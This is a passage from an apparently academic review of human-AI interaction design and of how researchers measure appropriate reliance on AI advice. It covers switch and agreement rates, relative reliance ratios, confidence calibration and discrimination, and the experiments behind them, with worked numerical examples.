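Liang and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses because everyone worked at the same company and participants had little time and only one task. Still, the croissant and latte examples support Yang's view that mock-ups miss the errors that matter. They also show that a team can find some of these errors before releasing the product if it can run the real model. A 30-minute session can't show what happens when an agent has ordered correctly for months and the user no longer checks the cart.

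### Guidelines, shared detail and earlier checks

In 2019, before Yang and colleagues explained why designers needed practical advice on AI, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. One is to make clear how well the system can do what it does, and another is to make clear why it did what it did. Both still make sense for language models, but they are hard to follow. To show users how well an AI works, a designer has to know where it fails, and the engineers may be the only people who have seen it fail.

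*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* found this gap throughout the industry's advice. The researchers collected 280 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other sources, and merged them into 249. These explained what teams should achieve but not how designers and engineers should work together to achieve it. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations. In one example of what could go wrong, an AI team devised labels for media content and gave them to a designer to fit into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, so the team had to do extensive rework and retrain the model.

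Successful teams shared unfinished technical and design details, which the researchers call "leaky abstractions". In software, an abstraction hides how a part works so that others can use it without knowing, and a leaky one reveals some of those inner workings. For example, an engineer might give the designer a spreadsheet of early predictions, including mistakes, so that she can plan for those mistakes while the model is still easy to change. With language models, designers and engineers go further and edit the same prompt. But in the 2023 sessions that Subramonyam and colleagues ran, designers and engineers at first tended to assume that writing the prompt was the other's job.

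Better teamwork does not help if the product is a bad idea. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Mismatches* to help teams notice this before they build anything. A mismatch occurs when a task needs better performance than a team can realistically achieve. The paper draws on 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 case studies from industry. It excludes deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography. The researchers used these cases to develop seven matrices, each a three-by-three grid on which a team places its idea. The first three in the table bear directly on whether to go ahead, and the other four help a team fill those in.

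| Matrix | What the team compares |
|---|---|
| Required performance | How well the AI is likely to work, and how well it must work to be useful |
| Disparate performance | The likely gap in performance between groups of people, and how much a gap would matter |
| Cost of errors | How often the AI is likely to be wrong, and how serious the consequences would be |
| Data quality | How good the data are, and how far the task tolerates poor data |
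| Model unobservables | How important the missing information is, and how much its absence would hurt performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how many the task can tolerate |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easy errors are to notice, and how much work it takes to deal with them |

Speech recognition can fall in different squares depending on how it is used. A voicemail transcript with several wrong words is still useful because the recipient can usually work out the message, but the same errors make a court transcript unusable because its exact wording matters. A small change can sometimes move an idea to a safer square. For example, if an image labeller tends to label female doctors as nurses, its makers can replace both labels with "medical professional".

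A team has to estimate how well the AI will work, but capability uncertainty prevents it from knowing this. A team using a language model can at least try some examples first. Saxena and colleagues applied the matrices to six cases themselves and got comments from about 28 researchers and practitioners. They have not shown that teams who use the matrices in advance build less harmful products, and a mismatch is easier to see in a project that has already failed.

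They give medical diagnosis by language models as an example of an idea that fails because its errors are hard to detect and correct. That judgement will need revisiting as models improve. Rarer errors would reduce the total harm, but each remaining error could be just as hard for a doctor to spot.

Designers now also use generative AI to come up with ideas for AI products. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), 18 designers had 20 minutes to invent an AI product around a human value of their choice. They were better at recognising possible harms than at saying how their idea served the value. They also worried that assumptions built into the AI tool could pass into the product. All of them used generative AI, so the study can't show whether they would have spotted more or fewer harms without it. Still,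 the matrices require attention to harm at this stage.

### What makes AI hard for its users

In *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, a 2021 workshop paper, Zhang and Hußmann argue that the main difficulty for users is "output uncertainty", the user's own doubt about whether a particular output is correct. They contrast their account with Yang's on this point, since a designer worries about all the answers a system might give.

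Zhang and Hußmann dispute the common assumption that AI is hard to use because it is complicated and opaque. They point out that most drivers don't know how their brakes work and don't need to, because the car slows down when they press the pedal. They contrast this with a program that sorts email by a few simple rules. The user can read every rule, but she still has to check the folders to be sure that an important message hasn't gone into the wrong one.

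The comparison leaves out that a driver notices at once if the brakes fail, while the email user may never find out about the missing message. Even a very accurate AI can therefore leave users in doubt if they rarely learn when it was wrong.

Output uncertainty is also different from the AI's confidence. Someone who throws a die knows the chance of a six is one in six, but not whether the next throw will be a six. Likewise, an AI can be right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, so a confidence score can reduce the user's doubt without removing it.

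Zhang and Hußmann prefer not to give people finished answers to accept or reject, since people are poor at supervising machines. They describe an image search tool that lets doctors mark the important part of a picture or adjust how much a clinical feature counts, so they can improve poor first results instead of rejecting them all. This works well for searching and editing, where a partly right result is still useful. It helps less when someone must choose between two options, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests.

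When a person does receive a finished answer, the designer's two problems become the user's. Because of capability uncertainty, the designer could not say beforehand how well the AI would handle this particular case, so the user has to ask how likely the answer is to be correct. A confidence score is meant to indicate this. Because of output complexity, the designer also could not foresee every answer and prepare reasons for it, as a face detector's designer could. When the user asks why they should believe the answer, any reasons must therefore come from the system along with the answer. As the latte order showed, those reasons can be wrong too.

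## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers can only tell whether a confidence score or an explanation makes people's reliance more appropriate if they know what each person would have decided without the AI.

### Answering before and after the advice

Most researchers therefore ask participants to answer each case twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The procedure comes from psychological research on how people use advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

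*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In one task, participants read 50 short profiles of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They answered, rated their confidence, and read the AI's prediction with a short explanation. They then picked out the facts mentioned in the explanation, to show they had read it, and answered again.

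A researcher can't interpret a participant's final answer without knowing her first one. If she ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI, its advice may have led her to abandon the right answer, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this difference important, especially ethically.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice changes how they treat it. They may cling to the answer they have committed to, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this made people reluctant to switch in their own experiment. Bad advice may also be less likely to mislead people who have already thought about the case. Results from such experiments probably apply better to the German radiologists, who read the images before any alert appears, than to a driver who sees the route planner's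 suggestion straight away.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds a further step by revealing the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages, to distinguish the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

### Agreement and switch rates

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from the same AI. Before they see the advice, they happen to give identical answers, and 70 of them are right. The AI gets 80 right. The cases divide as follows:

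- Both the person and the AI are right in 58.
- Only the AI is right in 22.
- Only the person is right in 12.
- Both are wrong in 8.

Anna and Ben keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them, so only the 34 disagreements can change their scores. Anna switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 6 of the 12 where only she is right. Adding the 58 cases where she and the AI are both right, her final score is 58 + 16 + 6 = 80. Ben switches in 20 of the 22 cases but keeps his own answer in only 2 of the 12, so he also scores 80.

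The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is 88% for Anna and 96% for Ben. Most of this agreement does not depend on the advice, since someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it in 66 cases.

The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only disagreements and measuring how often the person adopts the AI's answer. Anna switched in 22 of 34 disagreements (65%) and Ben in 30 of 34 (88%). But the measure treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. If a new interface made people like Anna behave like Ben, both rates would rise and accuracy would stay the same.

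The agreement rate and the switch rate can also diverge. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to predict reoffending with AI advice. When the advice came from five AIs instead of one, agreement with the majority rose from 80% to 85%, but the switch rate did not change significantly. Perhaps the majority's advice matched people's first answers more often than a single AI's did.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

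Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that account for whether the person or the AI was right. The ratios leave out cases where the two agreed from the start, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on herself.

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong.

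Some researchers also report accuracy after disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88% | 96% |
| Switch rate | 65% | 88% |
| Relative AI reliance | 73% (16 of 22) | 91% (20 of 22) |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% (6 of 12) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 65% | 65% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |

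The ratios show what Ben gained and lost by switching more often. They also show when a team will beat the AI alone. Anna gains a point on the AI each time she rightly keeps her own answer and loses one each time she wrongly keeps it. She does each six times, so she only matches the AI. Ben does each twice, so he matches it too. No value of either ratio is good in itself, because the outcome also depends on how many cases of each kind there are.

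Neither ratio alone measures discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who always switches has perfect relative AI reliance, and someone who never switches has perfect relative self-reliance. It is better to compare how often a person switches when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. The gap is wider for Anna (73% and 50%) than for Ben (91% and 83%), so Anna discriminates better. Ben makes up for it by following the AI more often, which helps because the AI is right in most of their disagreements.

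This comparison changes how the results of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment can be read. They analysed data from 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but this change was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that highlights can reduce underreliance, and they took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

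But a relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that people without highlights gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice only slightly more often, 29.6% of the time, so they seem to have kept most of their answers whether or not the advice was right. People with highlights switched to wrong advice 30.5% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, so they may have been a little better at telling right advice from wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant and the researchers tested each ratio separately, not the gap between them. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

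The trade-off between Anna and Ben also occurs in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba found a similar pattern when people predicting reoffending consulted three AIs. Relative AI reliance was 54% when all three disagreed with a participant and 31% when only two did, while relative self-reliance was 42% and 75%, respectively. Accuracy after disagreement was 53% with three AIs disagreeing and 47% with two, which was not a significant difference.

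Overall appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the higher overall figure as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, almost anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise that figure.

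### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would get 58 + 22 + 12 = 92 right, more than either Anna or Ben. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such a shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases, even at a sensible rate.

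To separate these, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right and picks the better one. The calculation needs four scores:

- *R₀*, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever partner is better overall. Here that is the AI, with 80.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score, taken here as 92.
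- *Rᵐ* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- *B* is the real person's score, which is 80 for both Anna and Ben.

The most that a person and an AI can gain by working together is Δ = *R* − *R₀*, or 12 points. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / Δ

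Anna follows the AI in 22 of the 34 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 22 times would choose the 22 cases where the AI is right and score 92. Anna has no reliance loss because she follows the AI as often as she should. Her discrimination loss is 12/12, or 100%, because she follows it in some cases where it is wrong and overrides it in some where it is right.

Ben follows the AI in 30 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who followed it in the same number would still have to accept 8 wrong answers and would score 84. Ben's reliance loss is 8/12, or 67%, and his discrimination loss is 4/12, or 33%.

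The switching figures showed that Anna discriminates better than Ben, even though Ben's discrimination loss is small. His loss is small because he follows the AI so often that he has few choices left to get wrong. Someone who followed it every time would have no discrimination loss. Rejecting eight more of the AI's answers at random would not help Ben, because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 cases where he follows it.

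The benchmark of 92 also assumes hindsight about which answer was right in each disagreement. Suppose the person's only clue is how sure she felt. She felt sure in 14 disagreements and was right in 9 of them, and she felt unsure in 20 and was right in 3. Her best policy is to keep her answer when sure and switch when unsure, which gives 58 + 9 + 17 = 84, so no policy based on that clue would reach 92.

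Guo and colleagues recognise that when every case is different, a benchmark calculated case by case is only an upper limit. They obtain a lower limit by grouping similar cases, finding the best choice for each group, and checking the result on data they had set aside.

They used the method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers.

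Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too often in their experiment with questions from a law school admission test. Participants did follow it more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than try to adjust their overall trust in it.

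In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is some evidence that the two-answer procedure affects the behaviour it is meant to measure.

### What participants need to know

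Saying that people rely too much on an AI implies that they could have known better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many experiments do not justify that claim. The paper compares relying on an AI to taking an umbrella because of a weather forecast, which isn't a bad choice just because the day stays dry. Researchers should compare the choice with the best one given the forecast, not with the weather that followed.

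Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and nothing about a case looks unusual. A person who follows the AI's advice when it is wrong has overrelied by the usual definition, even though she made the best choice given what she knew.

Hullman and colleagues require an experiment to give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. Participants must know their options, how the researchers will score each choice, and how likely each outcome is given what they see. Hardly anyone is perfectly rational, but researchers need this standard to measure how far people fall short.

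In an imaginary study, people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts which flights will be delayed and gives a confidence score. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each mistake will cost them 50 cents. Those who also see explanations follow more of the wrong advice, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed. Suppose 5 in 100 are delayed, and the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. It will predict a delay for 4 of the delayed flights and 19 of the punctual ones, so only 17% of its warnings will be correct. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings will be correct. A participant who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate can't tell which of these applies. She could work this out from the confidence score, but the study describes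 the score too vaguely for her to know exactly what it refers to.

When participants have enough information, researchers can investigate where they go wrong. Participants may start with a mistaken idea of how likely each outcome is, misread the display, fail to revise their beliefs properly, or choose badly given what they believe. If participants don't have enough information, they have to guess what is missing, and researchers can't distinguish a poor decision from a different guess.

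Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Only 7 judged people's answers by the same rule that determined their pay.

The objection also applies to Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They gave participants a general idea of the AI but did not tell them how accurate it was. They also selected the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half of them, no better than chance. They interpreted the low relative AI reliance as severe underreliance. But a participant who knew how the AI would perform on these reviews would have had little reason to switch to its answer, unless something in the review itself changed her mind.

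People outside the laboratory often don't know an AI's error rate either, and designers still need to find out how these people will behave. Hullman and colleagues don't object to studies that describe this behavior. Researchers who assign people to displays at random can still conclude that one display led to more accurate decisions than another, but they can't conclude that people with the worse display were biased.

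### Current practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. The 22 they found used these measures:

| Measure | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
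| Accuracy after disagreement | 5 |

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios have spread quickly since 2023, but researchers still calculate overreliance in different ways. An older approach counts every case in which the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer, whatever they answered first. Anna ends up with it in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, or 70%, although in 8 of those 14 her first answer was the same mistake. In the 12 cases where she was right at first, she switched to the AI's wrong answer in 6, so counting only those cases gives 50%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 6 cases by all 34 disagreements, which gives 18%. Readers therefore can't compare rates of overreliance from two papers without checking the formulas.

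More of these experiments measured overreliance than underreliance. In a study that measured only overreliance, a warning that scared people into rejecting nearly all advice would look like a success.

Nearly all the experiments used members of the public or crowdworkers, often on unfamiliar tasks. Seven of the experiments simulated the AI. Most measured reliance in one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes as people get used to a system.

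The measures also require each question to have a right answer and the person to either accept or reject the advice. This suits a verdict on a hotel review but not a letter drafted by a language model. The user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete a third, and there may be no single correct version to compare the result with. Raees and Papangelis found very little research on how to measure appropriate reliance in such cases.

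## Showing the AI's confidence as a number

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Like the measures of reliance, it suits questions that have a right answer. It is easy to display because most AI systems that choose between fixed options already calculate one.

### Where the score comes from

A classifier is an AI that sorts cases into categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". If it is a neural network, it first gives each category a raw score called a logit, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of category *i*, whose logit is *zᵢ*, is

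*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose the logits for a mammogram are 2 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer". Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of cancer is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. The classifier picks the more likely category and reports its probability as the confidence score. With two categories, the score can't fall below 50%, the same as a random guess.

A language model that writes free text does not choose from a fixed list of categories, so researchers estimate its confidence in other ways. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a model check the same sentence for factual errors 50 times. They used the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, each question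 20 times and had it state its confidence each time. After correction, the average stated confidence predicted accuracy better than agreement between the answers did.

### Calibration, and how engineers correct it

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct answers. Among all the answers to which the AI gives 70% confidence, 70% should be right. In general, for every level of confidence *c*,

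P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

To measure how far an AI falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ* / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

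| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The AI is overconfident by ten percentage points in the upper group and calibrated in the lower one. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six points.

Overconfidence is common. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but had worse calibration. It recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still used as its main benchmark. Engineers divide every logit by the same positive number *T*, the "temperature". If *T* is 2, the mammogram's logits become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. They choose the *T* that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. The largest logit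 stays the largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change.

Other methods work directly on the scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down. In the table above, isotonic regression would relabel 90% as 80% and leave 60% unchanged.

A correction to the confidence number may stop working when the cases change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier findings that accuracy and calibration both get worse on data unlike the training data. Capability uncertainty therefore applies to calibration too, since a hospital with a different X-ray machine might see 90% confidence on answers that are right far less often.

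### Calibrated scores can still be useless

An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. For that, the score also needs discrimination, meaning it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measure discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence score carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. For the AI in the table, the AUC is 0.62, counting ties as half. Relabelling 90% as 80% fixes the calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.62, because the answers are still ranked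 in the same order. Li and Steyvers point out that engineers can often correct calibration after training, but can't easily improve discrimination without changing the model.

Better discrimination can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, whatever the AI's confidence, and can choose between two AI systems. The first is right in 80% of cases and always shows 80% confidence. Her best strategy is to follow it every time, which makes her right in 80% of cases. The second is right in 75% of cases, but it shows 95% confidence in half of all cases and 55% in the rest, and both figures are accurate. If she follows it at 95% and uses her own judgement at 55%, she will be right in (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5% of cases.

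Li and Steyvers worked out mathematically when this reversal occurs, then tested their predictions on distorted photographs that people and 20 versions of image classifiers had already labelled. For each photograph, a statistical rule chose between a person's answer and a classifier's, based on how often each had been right at that level of confidence. Better discrimination by either the person or the classifier improved the combined result, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. When people were barely better than guessing, the model predicted that the combined result would depend almost entirely on the AI's accuracy. Nobody in the study saw any advice, so the results show how much confidence scores could contribute if people used them perfectly.

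### When to follow the AI

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) states the ideal rule: use the AI's answer when its confidence is higher than the person's, and the person's answer when hers is higher. If both are well calibrated, this amounts to following the AI when

P(AI correct) > P(person correct)

The rule matters only when the person and the AI disagree, and disagreement is a reason for doubt. Suppose the AI is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question, the person is 70% confident in hers, and their errors are independent. In 100 such cases, both will be right in 56, only the AI in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6. When they disagree, the AI is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. The person should still follow it, but with less confidence than the 80% score suggests.

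The interface shows the AI's confidence, but the person has to compare it with her own estimate of how likely she is to be right. If she feels 90% sure but is right only 65% of the time, she will reject advice she ought to take. People may not be good at making this estimate. Participants in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The AI's score may also interfere with the comparison, since *As Confidence Aligns* describes how people's confidence in themselves can shift with the AI's.

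*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tried to bring people's confidence in their own judgments closer to their actual accuracy. In three online studies, participants read short profiles from an American census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Ma and colleagues first studied 94 people to look for a link between self-confidence and reliance on the AI. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and answered again. Those with poorly calibrated self-confidence overrelied and underrelied more, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. The study used the older measure of overreliance, on which people who are bad at the task also do worse. About half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, which made no significant difference to their accuracy.

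For the next study, 241 people made predictions without an AI. The researchers compared a control group with three ways to improve self-confidence:

- Before rating their confidence, some participants had to say what might make their answer wrong.
- Others could bet up to ten coins on each answer, which the researchers later converted into money.
- The rest first practised on 20 extra cases. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

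All three groups made more accurate predictions than the control group. Imagining being wrong and practising with feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't. People who had to imagine being wrong found the task more demanding. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two groups whose calibration improved rated theirs.

In the last study, 117 people made predictions with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them practised with feedback beforehand. When they disagreed with the AI, the trained group more often went with whichever side was more confident. They rejected good advice less often, but their overreliance and their accuracy after disagreement did not change significantly. They also made more errors than the untrained group when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Going with the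 more confident side leads to such errors even when the AI is well calibrated.

The trained group's final answers were more accurate than those of the untrained group and the AI, which was right 75% of the time. But the trained group already averaged 78% before seeing any advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. They had practised on 20 more cases with the answers supplied, so they may have become better at predicting incomes. The study is therefore better evidence that practice improves accuracy than that calibrating people's self-confidence helps them use AI advice.

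### The experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy

The experiment that first made this problem clear used the same kind of task. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) expected that people who saw a confidence score would follow the AI more when it was more confident, and so make more accurate decisions.

The researchers recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute was a number showing how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. They added these numbers so that participants would do nearly as well as the AI. In many earlier experiments, the AI had been so much better than the participants that anything that made them follow it would have improved their results.

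Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each profile, they made their own prediction, saw some information about the AI's prediction, and chose which one to submit. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that the researchers varied three things independently and so created eight groups, each with nine people:

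- Participants either saw the AI's confidence or didn't. The screen expressed it as a frequency, such as being correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people.
- They either saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it.
- The AI either used all eight attributes or lacked marital status, and in the second case participants knew that they had a fact the AI did not.

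The AI was well calibrated. The researchers chose equal numbers of profiles from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than they would have in a random sample. This reduced the AI's accuracy from about 84% to 75%.

Without the confidence score, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, as expected, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Below that, the score made little difference, although people seemed slightly warier when confidence was under 60%. The pattern was the same whether or not they could see the AI's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance.

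Showing the score did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers. People working without the AI were right 65% of the time. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Still, it is surprising that a detectable change in reliance had so little effect on accuracy.

Giving participants a person's marital status but withholding it from the AI also made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. The advantage was probably too small to matter. Without this attribute, the AI was right 83% of the time on ordinary test data, only one percentage point less than the full version, so the other seven attributes must have conveyed nearly the same information.

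The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a local explanation, a chart whose coloured bars showed how far each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. Only nine new people took part. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 18 participants from the first experiment, half of whom had seen the confidence score and half only the prediction.

People who saw the bars did not follow the AI more when it was more confident, and they switched about as often as those who saw only the prediction. Their final accuracy was not significantly different from the other groups'. They could have worked out the AI's confidence from the chart, because bars that nearly cancel out mean a close decision. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning didn't realise this and just checked whether the main reason looked sensible, which it usually did. Being married,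 for example, could be the main reason for predicting a high income whether the AI was sure or not. The experiment suggests that people may not notice the AI's doubt in a chart that doesn't state it, but with nine participants it can't show that explanations of this kind are useless.

### Why accuracy did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard. On average, people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so even when it was unsure and they had good reason to doubt it, their own answers were no better. When the AI was sure, people usually agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to switch to its answer changed few decisions.

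A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI judges 200 cases. It is sure in 100 and gets 90 of those right, and it is unsure in the other 100 and gets 60 right. Its accuracy is therefore 75%. A person working alone gets 130 right, or 65%. She decides to follow the AI when it is sure and to use her own judgement when it isn't. Her result depends on where her 130 right answers fall:

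| Which cases the person finds hard | Right where AI is sure | Right where AI is unsure | Right with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cases as the AI | 80 | 50 | 90 + 50 = 140 (70%) |
| No relation to the AI's confidence | 65 | 65 | 90 + 65 = 155 (77.5%) |
| The opposite cases | 50 | 80 | 90 + 80 = 170 (85%) |

The AI, its score and the person's overall accuracy are identical in all three rows. In the top row, using her own judgement when the AI is unsure leaves her worse off than following it every time. The ideal rule there is to follow the AI in both groups, since it is more accurate than she is in both, so the score makes no difference to her decisions. She could still gain if she knew which of her own answers were right, but she can't learn that from the AI's score.

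This explanation fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. They asked others to test whether a score improves decisions when people and the AI make different errors.

### Tests with different errors

A direct test would use a task where people do better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about, and would show the AI's confidence score to only half of the participants. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each lack part of this design.

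Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI and 475 online workers check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for giving one of the best results on these same sentences, but a range of other cut-offs were also more accurate than the AI alone.

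In this arrangement a computer applied the ideal rule, and the workers never saw a score. Jain and colleagues then showed other workers the AI's verdict and its confidence. On the same 280 sentences, the display helped when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw it did worse than those without help. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When the AI's confidence was 60%, people should have relied on their own research, but many apparently didn't. The experiment included only sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or less, so it can't show whether high scores would have helped people accept good advice.

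People may also rarely be right where the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried the same division of labour on 1,586 questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of their participants on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the right answer when either had it would have reached only about 78%. Using confidence to choose raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to confirm. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, although these were among the tasks where people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's errors on the science questions.

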